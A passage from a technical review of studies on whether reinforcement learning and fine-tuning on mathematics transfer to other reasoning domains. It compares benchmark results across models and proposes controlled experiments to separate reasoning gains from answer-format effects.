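| ACPBench | 54.3 / 66.1 | 69.3 / 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 / 63.5 | 76.5 / 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 68.1 |
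| HaluEval | 35.8 / 29.1 | 61.2 / 60.2 |
| CoQA | 11.8 / 53.6 | 52.3 / 78.6 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The median change was a gain of about 2 points for Qwen and a loss of about 1 point for Gemma. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests.

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma barely improved at mathematics either and so had little to transfer. The two models also came from different developers and were at different stages of training. Gemma's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model was a base model.

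The two Qwen runs are easier to compare. Cheng and colleagues measured the untrained model's ACPBench score at 54.3%, five times Huan and colleagues' figure for the same model, which strongly supports the format explanation. On the four reasoning tests used above, with one of the mathematics tests replaced by another, the index is now about 20. Huan and colleagues' RL copy improved slightly at following instructions and by 5 points on HaluEval, while Cheng and colleagues' copy fell by almost 7 points on each.

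Two of the losses in the Berkeley run had different causes. One ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model issued a single correct request to the software tool. The RL copy issued the same request, then invented further conversation and repeated the request, and the grader marked the answer wrong. A HaluEval question asked which of two magazines began first. The supplied background dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, but the RL copy accepted the claim that *First for Women* was older. Its answer was in the right form, so this loss was an error of judgment.

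SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen on 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen suffered less because the solutions came from a model in its own family and resembled its own outputs. But SFT also raised Qwen's GPQA score to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% after RL.

A Qwen copy trained on both mathematics and programming scored 30.2% on CodeContests and 72.1% on ACPBench, compared with 23.6% and 66.1% for the copy trained on mathematics alone. It did slightly worse at calling tools and following instructions, so these results give little support to the idea that each added subject improves all other abilities.

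### Five ways to train on mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025): continued pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on science and engineering questions, SFT on short worked solutions, SFT on long solutions in which the solver checks and corrects the work, and RL. They trained some of the models and downloaded others, and compared each with a counterpart without the mathematics training.

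| Training | Model | Other reasoning tests that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| Continued pretraining | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| SFT, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT, short solutions | Math-CoT | 2 of 8 |
| SFT, short solutions as code | Math-PoT | 2 of 8 |
| SFT, long solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
| SFT, mostly mathematics, long solutions | s1.1 | 5 of 6 |
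| RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 of 4 |
| RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 4 |
| RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 4 |

LIMO was trained on only 817 mathematics examples, yet its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading. Its average LogiQA answer grew from 414 tokens to 2,303. To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues had another model shorten the solutions used to train s1.1, then trained a new copy on the same questions with the shorter solutions. This copy scored 59.6% on LogiQA, lower than the model scored before this training. The gain therefore seems to come from working at length, which the mathematics examples prompted the model to do in other subjects.

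The RL results are less uniform than they appear from the counts. Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.6 points on GPQA but moved by a point or less on the three other tests. Its training also penalised answers outside the expected box, so part of the gain may come from better answer formatting. In Huan and colleagues' audit of what appears to be the same pair of models, the GPQA score fell from 37.5% to 29.3%. When two teams disagree about whether a model improved, the prompt and scoring program probably matter more than the training.

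Zhou and colleagues also tried SFT on three collections that weren't limited to mathematics, covering programming, general reasoning and knowledge. The programming collection markedly improved performance on logic puzzles, but none of the three improved performance broadly.

### Imitation with more practice

The finding that RL is gentler than SFT depends partly on when researchers stop the SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. After a single pass through the data, they reproduced Huan and colleagues' pattern, with large gains in mathematics and a fall in following instructions from 64.2% to 54.3%. They then continued for eight passes and repeated the whole run three times. The averages were:

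| Training step | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

At step 20 the model's GPQA answers averaged about 23,000 tokens, up from about 1,000 before training. It had learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra length well. By the end, the answers were down to about 9,000 tokens and the scores were higher than before training. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each made only one and a half passes over the training data, so both groups may have stopped before their scores recovered. But InternLM and Granite, two models from other developers, still followed instructions worse at the end than before training.

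Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of steps. The SFT model scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including GPQA (63.3% against 51.2%) and LiveCodeBench (55.1% against 44.0%). They caution that they did not match the total computing power. Their RL model was also a weak baseline because it had learned little contest mathematics, scoring 19.7% on AIME 2024 compared with Huan and colleagues' 55.7%.

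Another run replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but its long solutions involve repeated trying, checking and backtracking. Training on it raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 77.8% to 91.5% and its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 43.8%. InternLM, a weaker reasoner with more parameters, gained less than a point on MATH500. In a comparison of four Qwen models, the largest improved broadly after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved very little. Transfer therefore seems to need a capable base model.

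Longer SFT also weakened the model's refusals. The share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B fully answered rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. It rose only to 23.3% when Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the same solutions. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen copy also fell from 74.0% to 66.3% on a test of refusals after RL.

### Separating reasoning from format

Reinforcement learning on mathematics has usually harmed other abilities less than briefly training a model to imitate another model's solutions, but nobody has yet shown that it reliably improves them. The gains in science, programming and planning may be real, but they vary with the model and the laboratory, and some of the largest come from tests on which the base model's answers were unreadable. Even without further training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.4% on MATH500 in one laboratory, 75.5% in another and 77.8% in a third.

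The easiest improvement would be to rescore the answers these teams have already generated, using graders who accept a clear answer in any form and don't see the answer key. That might resolve much of the disagreement about ACPBench, CoQA and HaluEval without a new training run.

A new experiment would need to control for gains that come from learning the answer format. Researchers could train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics and another on the same problems with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. Any gain on science or planning that both copies shared would come from format, and only the difference between them could count as better reasoning. Comparison with a third copy, trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, would show whether RL adds anything beyond that practice. Each version would need several runs, because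 Ren and colleagues' three identical runs typically differed by about a point, more than the whole gain in following instructions that Huan and colleagues found. Researchers would also have to test at many stages of training, to avoid mistaking a temporary dip for a permanent loss, and use base models from several developers.

Training a model on other tasks and testing it on mathematics would help explain any remaining gain. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT and RL only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several rules at once, then studied its mathematics. They describe the conditions under which RL transfers between subjects as "under-explored". If training on puzzles improved mathematics about as much as the reverse, the likely cause would be a shared skill, such as checking and backtracking.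 If only training on mathematics helped, the knowledge in the problems would be a better explanation, and practice on other checkable tasks might not have the same effect.

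## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning or brings out what was already there

RL on mathematics may teach a model new ways of reasoning, or it may only make the model use those it learned in pretraining more often. Which of these is true affects how far transfer can go. If RL only selects among methods the base model already has, no amount of practice on mathematics can make the model a better negotiator than its pretraining allowed. Developers who wanted more would have to change the pretraining text or show the model worked examples. They could also estimate in advance what RL might bring out by sampling the base model many times. If RL can build new methods, a trained model might have abilities that sampling the base model would never have found.

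### What repeated attempts reveal

Most researchers approach the question through Pass@N. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When a model gets hundreds of attempts at each problem, an occasional success counts almost as much as a frequent one. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After RL, the model solves the easier problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the harder one. Average Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45% even though the model can now solve only one of the problems, while Pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

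Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with their RL-trained versions on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version in 128 attempts. In one training run that the team tracked from start to finish, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

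A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the problems that the models solved least often. Of 25 such school word problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. The team also found that the base model assigned the RL model's answers about the same probability as the answers it was most likely to give itself, although this check covered only two contest problems, with 16 answers to each.

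Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds what current RL can achieve. Imitation did not have this limit. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the base model's size did not cause RL's limit. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, and their answers were often unformatted or nonsensical. These failures lower the share of problems solved in one attempt much more than the share solved within 256, so some of RL's lead at one attempt probably came from learning to format answers.

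A small test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports the same conclusion. It covered 29 school word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right afterward. The base model solved every one of them within 64 random attempts, and 23.5% of them on a single attempt. For these problems, RL made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

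### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more RL would eventually overtake the base model, and they tested on problems that base models can often solve with enough attempts. Longer runs sometimes help. In the study that included the 29-problem test, restarting RL from an apparent plateau and continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that ignores format. That is a gain in reasoning, but the base model may still have been able to find the same answers by sampling.

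In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a study of prolonged training, as evidence that RL can do more than bring out existing abilities. ProRL reported that long training let a model solve letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. But the model was trained on a large mixture of tasks, so it is hard to tell where a new ability came from.

Sun and colleagues therefore designed a test based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a small programming language based on the game and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the programs in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts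 at each.

Ordinary RL failed too, because every attempt scored zero. The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model began to learn, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. The team then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and by the end of training it solved the whole test set.

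This is the best evidence that RL can take a model beyond what sampling the base model would suggest. The method may still have come from pretraining in a looser sense, because the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, and the model already knew how to program. The training and test puzzles also came from one family, so the success is near transfer. In a separate set of tasks, models trained to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball could handle harder versions and combine skills they had practised separately, such as simulating a rotating container and a rotating object. They struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path.

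Partial credit was essential, and it is easy to give in programming because a program can pass some tests and fail others. Where partial credit is unavailable, as in most negotiations, developers can get past the zero-reward stage by showing the model how a stronger one reasons. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to make the new patterns reliable. Both Pass@1 and Pass@256 rose above the base model's across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues concluded about RL alone.

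### Fewer routes, and some unfamiliar ones

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by the Berkeley team whose transfer scores appeared in the previous section, examined how the solutions themselves changed. Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and collected 16 answers to each from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from a copy they had trained on mathematics. A language model described the method behind each answer and grouped the answers by method, without being told which model had written them or whether they were right. Two answers that differ only in notation or in a slip of arithmetic use the same method, while an algebraic shortcut and a search through all the cases are different methods.

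The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that lie at least a given distance apart. The base model used three routes in its 16 answers. Eight used binary search (searching a sorted list by repeatedly halving it), six compared the numbers pair by pair, and two sorted the positions. All 16 answers from the trained copy used binary search.

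RL also produced routes that were missing from the base model's answers, and 487 of the trained copy's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used them. On another programming question, which asked where one pattern occurs near another, all 16 of the base model's answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained copy's answers used binary search.

The base model may be able to use a route that doesn't appear in a sample of 16 answers. If it takes a route once in 50 attempts on average, 16 answers will omit that route 72% of the time. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some routes absent from the first, and the 12.7% means little without knowing what share of routes that would be. Binary search was certainly not new to this base model, which had used it for half of its answers to the earlier question.

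Cheng and colleagues also collected 1,024 answers to each problem in six tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 / 87.1 | 97.8 / 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 33.5 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 24.0 | 76.7 / 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 / 25.8 | 63.1 / 63.7 |
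| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.7 / 46.0 | 100.0 / 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 / 9.9 | 34.0 / 51.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every test, but Pass@1024 fell on three and rose on three. Several of the Pass@1024 changes mean very little. GPQA offers four options per question, so a model guessing at random would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems out of 30, one of which the base model had answered correctly three times and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, and the trained copy answered one of them correctly only once.

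The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss because a random plan has little chance of working. Each of the 100 problems requires a plan that moves coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes with an intermediate stop. The rise from 34 to 51 problems solved is large, and Gemma went from 16 to 30 after the same mathematics training. However, Gemma's Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it became less reliable on problems it could already solve.

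Gemma's most striking gain was on a problem with three boxes, which it failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL on mathematics and solved in 749 (73%) afterwards. Since it failed 1,024 times in a row, its success rate before RL was probably below 0.3%. In one pair of answers that the team compared, both plans were in the right format, but the plan from before RL delivered only the red box and the later one delivered all three.

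Training can also make a model lose a method entirely. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. The copy trained on both mathematics and programming never solved it, because all its programs ran out of time. That copy solved 228 of the 377 problems at least once and the base model solved 238, although the trained copy had a higher Pass@1, at 31.6% against the base model's 19.7%.

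### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these gains and losses with a simplified model of reasoning in two stages. Given a problem, the model chooses a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Its chance of success is

*P*(success) = the sum over all valid strategies *z* of *P*(choosing *z*) × *P*(right answer using *z*).

RL on mathematics raises the probability of strategies that lead to correct answers on the training problems. Because the model represents different problems in overlapping ways, its preferences shift on other tasks as well. The theory predicts that after long training, the model keeps only the strategies that the training problems supported most widely, in their original proportions.

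Suppose, purely for illustration, that a base model faces a new task and chooses direct calculation with probability 0.5, thinking about what other people want with probability 0.3, and listing the possible cases with probability 0.2. Mathematics rewards calculation and case-listing but never requires thinking about what anyone wants. The two surviving strategies had a combined probability of 0.7, so after RL the preferences become

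- calculation: 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71
- other people's wants: 0
- listing cases: 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29

On a new timetabling task that requires listing cases, the model now chooses the right strategy 29% of the time instead of 20%. On a negotiation that depends on what the other side wants, its chance of success falls from up to 30% to zero, because it has lost the only strategy that works. RL on the same mathematics problems therefore helps with one task and hurts the other, without teaching the model a new strategy.

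The same reweighting can raise Pass@1024. If a valid strategy starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the strategies that survive training start with a combined probability of 1%, training makes the valid strategy 100 times as likely. If the model always carries it out correctly, Pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. Reweighting could therefore account for the BoxNet gains, since it can help most when the base model almost never chooses a good plan.

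The result depends on the assumptions that RL changes the weights with which the model picks strategies and answers, but not its internal representation of a problem, and that the representations of the training problems do not overlap with one another, although they may overlap with those of new tasks. It also depends on training continuing indefinitely with a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without any penalty, the model would keep only the likeliest valid strategy, which in the example is calculation. The example also requires that calculation and case-listing work on equally many of the relevant training problems, since otherwise the one that works on more would displace the other. Finally, turning these preferences into success rates requires assuming that training on mathematics does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task.

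Real runs are short, so the neglected strategy would usually become rarer instead of vanishing. The assumption that matters most for transfer is that the library of strategies is fixed. Because the theory starts with every strategy already in place, it shows that reweighting alone would be enough to produce the mixture of gains and losses in the experiments, but it cannot show that RL never adds a strategy. It may not cover the invented programs for *Manufactoria*.

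The theory also implies that gains should level off, because the share of attempts that use a good strategy cannot exceed 100%. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, one that flattens and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power. They then continued both Qwen runs to step 350. Scores for the copy trained on mathematics and programming flattened on several tests, while scores for the copy trained on mathematics alone followed the rising curve more closely. The mathematics-only run may not have reached its plateau in so few extra steps.

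### Learning mathematics from puzzles

If a model gets better at mathematics after training that contains none, the gain can't be explained by practice on similar problems during that training. Maniparambil and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had been through instruction tuning but no RL, and trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle in which the solver fills in a grid or connects its parts. Their hardest test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

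| Stage of training | Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | 29% |
| After RL with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

Both versions of RL started from the imitation stage. Each step in the table is a difference of six or seven problems, but the gain from 16 to 36 is large for a model that saw no mathematics during the experiment. The gain was smaller on HMMT, a contest set of 123 problems, where the score rose from 46.3% after the imitation stage to 49.6% after RL with the bonus, or about four problems.

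To find out what had changed, the team trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning as one of nine operations, such as planning, calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. Before any puzzle training, the model's answers to olympiad problems averaged 2.8 labelled passages and contained almost no hypotheses or backtracking. After it was trained to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions, its answers averaged 19.6 labelled passages, including 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 instances of backtracking. The model picked up most of these habits from the stronger one.

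Ordinary RL then doubled the longest unbroken run of calculation and checking, from 3.2 to 6.6 passages on average. Hypotheses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. This resembles the fall in the number of routes that Cheng and colleagues measured, because in both cases RL made the model commit to fewer approaches and follow them further.

To counter that narrowing, the bonus gave extra reward to a correct solution if a frozen copy of the model from the imitation stage gave low probability to its reasoning. Hypotheses and backtracking moved back towards their earlier frequency, and Pass@32 rose by another seven points. RL therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range, and at least part of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed may come from rewarding every correct answer equally.

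Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the improvement to better search and checking over mathematics the model already knew. They chose their starting model because it retained mathematical knowledge from pretraining and instruction tuning. Training on the puzzles taught it to use that knowledge more persistently, so the result is stronger evidence for the transfer of general problem-solving habits than for new mathematical ability.

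### Learning mathematics from games

Games against an opponent are closer to strategic competence than puzzles are, and they can also train a model without any mathematics problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it play against itself, so that its opponent improved as it did. It played three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One player's gain was always the other's loss, and the model received a reward only when a game ended. The team compared its scores before and after training on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge.

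| Model | Average before training | After imitating a stronger model's games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training against a player that moved at random made the model worse, and training against a fixed opponent helped only until the model learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to look for habits that appeared in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

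The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Self-play seems to have taught the base models much of what ordinary further training would have taught them. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, because the model wrote its moves in a box and many mathematics tests expect answers in one.

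In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games but also had GPT-4 judge its reasoning. The model received the full reward from a game only if its reasoning was abstract, for example if it compared expected values instead of following a rule of thumb such as folding a low card. It earned a further reward when its reasoning deepened from turn to turn. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 20%, or three more problems out of 30, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 10 points to 77.9%.

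Liu and colleagues reported that the SPIRAL method raised a model's score on AMC-23, a mathematics contest, from 42.4% to 61.6%. When the team reran the method with its published code, the trained model scored 45%, compared with 50% for the untrained model. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, and the two teams' untrained scores differed by more than seven points, so a single contest is a poor measure of either method.

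In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games and checked each one by having a different model implement the rules independently. This produced 29 families of games and 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned by imitating a larger Qwen model's play, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play RL then raised it to 64.9%.

Li and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Imitating the same larger model on only the three SPIRAL games, with an equal amount of text, gave an average of 60.6%, and imitating its solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, with no games, gave 60.8%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning to reason as the larger model does. The subject of the examples changed the average by less than two points, and RL added another 2.4.

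### Games, mathematics and code compared

The studies above compare game training with no training or with other ways of learning from games. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compares RL on games with RL on mathematics and on code. It has more than 360 game tasks, in which the model sees the state of the game as a grid of text characters and chooses from a list of named actions. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the tasks for 100 steps, with 1,024 episodes per step.

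Creus Castanyer and colleagues then tested the game-trained model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems that a program can generate and score. It scored 63.48%, higher than the base model, a model trained on mathematics and a model trained on code. They take this as evidence that training on games can transfer better than training on mathematics or code.

That conclusion depends on how well the other two models were trained. If they practised on only a small collection of problems, the comparison reflects the variety of practice as much as its subject. Reasoning Gym also includes game-like tasks, such as BoxNet planning and letter puzzles laid out in two dimensions, so a model that has learned to track objects on text grids has practised something very like part of the test. A fairer trial would train all three copies on the same number of distinct problems with the same computing power,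 and would also test them on subjects far from any they trained on.

### Why the distinction is partly one of degree

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many failed attempts it takes to conclude that the base model lacked it. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts, so no ability is strictly absent from a model. They treat a problem as within reach if the base model solves it in about 1,000 attempts. By that standard, the skills learned on *Manufactoria* and the three-box problem are probably new, while most of the gains on contest mathematics come from abilities the base model already had.

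A method that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts is practically useless to most users, because they can't easily pick out the attempt that worked. Someone with a mathematics problem whose answer is known can run the model 1,000 times and check each result, but someone preparing for a merger has no program to pick the best of 1,000 opening offers. RL that makes a rare method dependable therefore gives the person planning the merger a useful ability, whether or not the method was already in the base model.

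The base model may also already know a lot about strategy that RL could bring out, since pretraining text covers war and commerce. If RL on mathematics only changes how often a model uses the methods it already has, it could still make the model a noticeably better strategist, but only if it happens to favour the methods that strategy requires. Cheng and colleagues' experiments and theory give little reason to expect that, and the methods that bargaining needs could just as easily become rarer.

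### A test that would settle it

The two-stage model suggests an experiment that sampling alone cannot replace. If RL only changes which strategy a model chooses, the base model should do just as well once someone tells it which strategy to use. If the base model still fails with that advice, RL has also taught the trained copy how to carry the strategy out. Researchers could run the experiment as follows:

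1. Invent several families of problem after the base model's pretraining has ended, as Sun and colleagues did with *Manufactoria*, and include some that involve a rival or a partner. Keep only problems that the base model fails in several thousand attempts and that are hard to guess.
2. Train one copy of the model by RL on mathematics alone and another with the previous section's reward for any readable answer.
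3. For each problem that the mathematics copy solves, write a one-sentence description of its strategy and add it to the base model's prompt. Give the base model equally long but irrelevant advice on a second round, to check that any extra hint doesn't help by itself.
4. Score the steps of each solution as well as the final answer.

With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could also search the published pretraining data for the strategies that appeared after RL. If one-sentence hints closed nearly all of the gap, pretraining would set the limit on transfer, and a developer could estimate that limit before starting RL by giving the base model good hints. If a large gap remained on the problems that involve a rival, practice on mathematics would have taught the model a strategic skill it had lacked.

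## Whether reasoning gains reach law, medicine and open-ended writing

Lawyers and doctors rely on many facts that practice in algebra doesn't teach. Much of their work, like nearly all writing, also has no single right answer that a program can check. A multiple-choice medical exam involves only the first difficulty and writing a short story involves mostly the second, so researchers can study the two separately.

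### Eighteen models before and after training

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they were built from. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The comparison used four tests in mathematics, seven in programming and five that need specialist knowledge, in medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. After RL, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on tests in the domain a model was trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points on tests outside it.

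A few models have a large effect on these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even at the kind of task they had practised. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which learned from programming problems it had generated, had the widest gap, gaining 30.12 points in programming and losing 23.31 elsewhere. Yet its score rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on school word problems and from 22.8% to 76.1% on checking claims against tables. The average gives every question the same weight and no other score fell by more than 8 points, so the overall loss must come mainly from LegalBench, a law test on which the model fell from 61.7% to 17.5%.

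The gain in programming is also doubtful. The starting model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a test of writing short programs, while a smaller model from the same family scored 67.3%. The scorer probably couldn't read the larger model's programs. Without this model and its 14-billion-parameter version, which also started from very low scores, the average in-domain gain disappears.

Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming. Those trained only on programming gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. Across all the models trained on either subject or both, the average score on specialist tests barely changed (−0.27). Hu and colleagues also report a gain of 21.40 points in mathematics for models trained on specialist material. Most of that gain seems to come from one Nvidia model trained to follow instructions, whose AIME 2024 score rose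 from 2.9% to 56.2%. The two models trained on finance got worse on most of the mathematics tests.

### One small model trained three ways

The developers of the 18 models had used different methods and data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects.

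| Test | Before | Mathematics | Programming | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
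| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

No copy improved by a statistically significant amount on the combined tests outside its own domain, although the copy trained on other subjects did gain significantly in mathematics. Law scores stayed within half a point of their starting level whatever the training, medicine scores rose on one test and fell on the other, and finance scores fell for all three copies. The copy trained on other subjects did worst in finance, although its average reward on its training questions rose by 71%.

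Training on mathematics raised six of the seven programming scores, while training on programming raised two mathematics scores and lowered two. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a small model trained to pick the correct solution from several attempts. Training on mathematics raised its share of correct choices in programming from 34.7% to 36.5%, close to the 36.8% it reached by training on programming. Training on programming improved its choices on AIME problems, but not on those from the harder HMMT contest.

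Most of these effects are smaller than the differences between runs. Hu and colleagues trained the mathematics copy again in a longer run and tested it after one pass through the data, as before. Its score on MATH500 fell from 87.1% in the original run to 72.6%, while its score on MedQA rose from 23.3% to 30.8%. Training on mathematics therefore seems to harm medical performance in the original run but improve it in the longer one.

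### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to how similar the reasoning is between subjects. They call mathematics and programming structured because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. They call law, finance and medicine unstructured because the solver has to interpret long documents, weigh conflicting evidence and cope with missing information. On their account, gains transfer easily between structured subjects but don't reach unstructured ones, and the unstructured subjects have too little in common for gains in one to improve another.

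To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 test questions, then had another model label each step as one of eight types, such as setting up the problem, planning, executing a step or verifying. They compared the mix of steps in two subjects with the Jeffreys divergence,

*J* = sum over all step types of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of that type in the two subjects. Identical mixes give zero. The result was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the specialist subjects, and 0.69 between programming and the specialist subjects.

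These figures are consistent with the transfer between mathematics and programming, but they don't support the rest of the explanation. The average divergence between two specialist tests was 0.19, almost the same as between mathematics and programming, so by this measure practice on one specialist subject should help with another. The measure is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why practice in mathematics helps programming more than practice in programming helps mathematics. Missing facts are a simpler explanation for law and medicine. Better planning and checking won't help a model name a drug's side effects if it never learned them.

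### Mathematics gains from almost any practice

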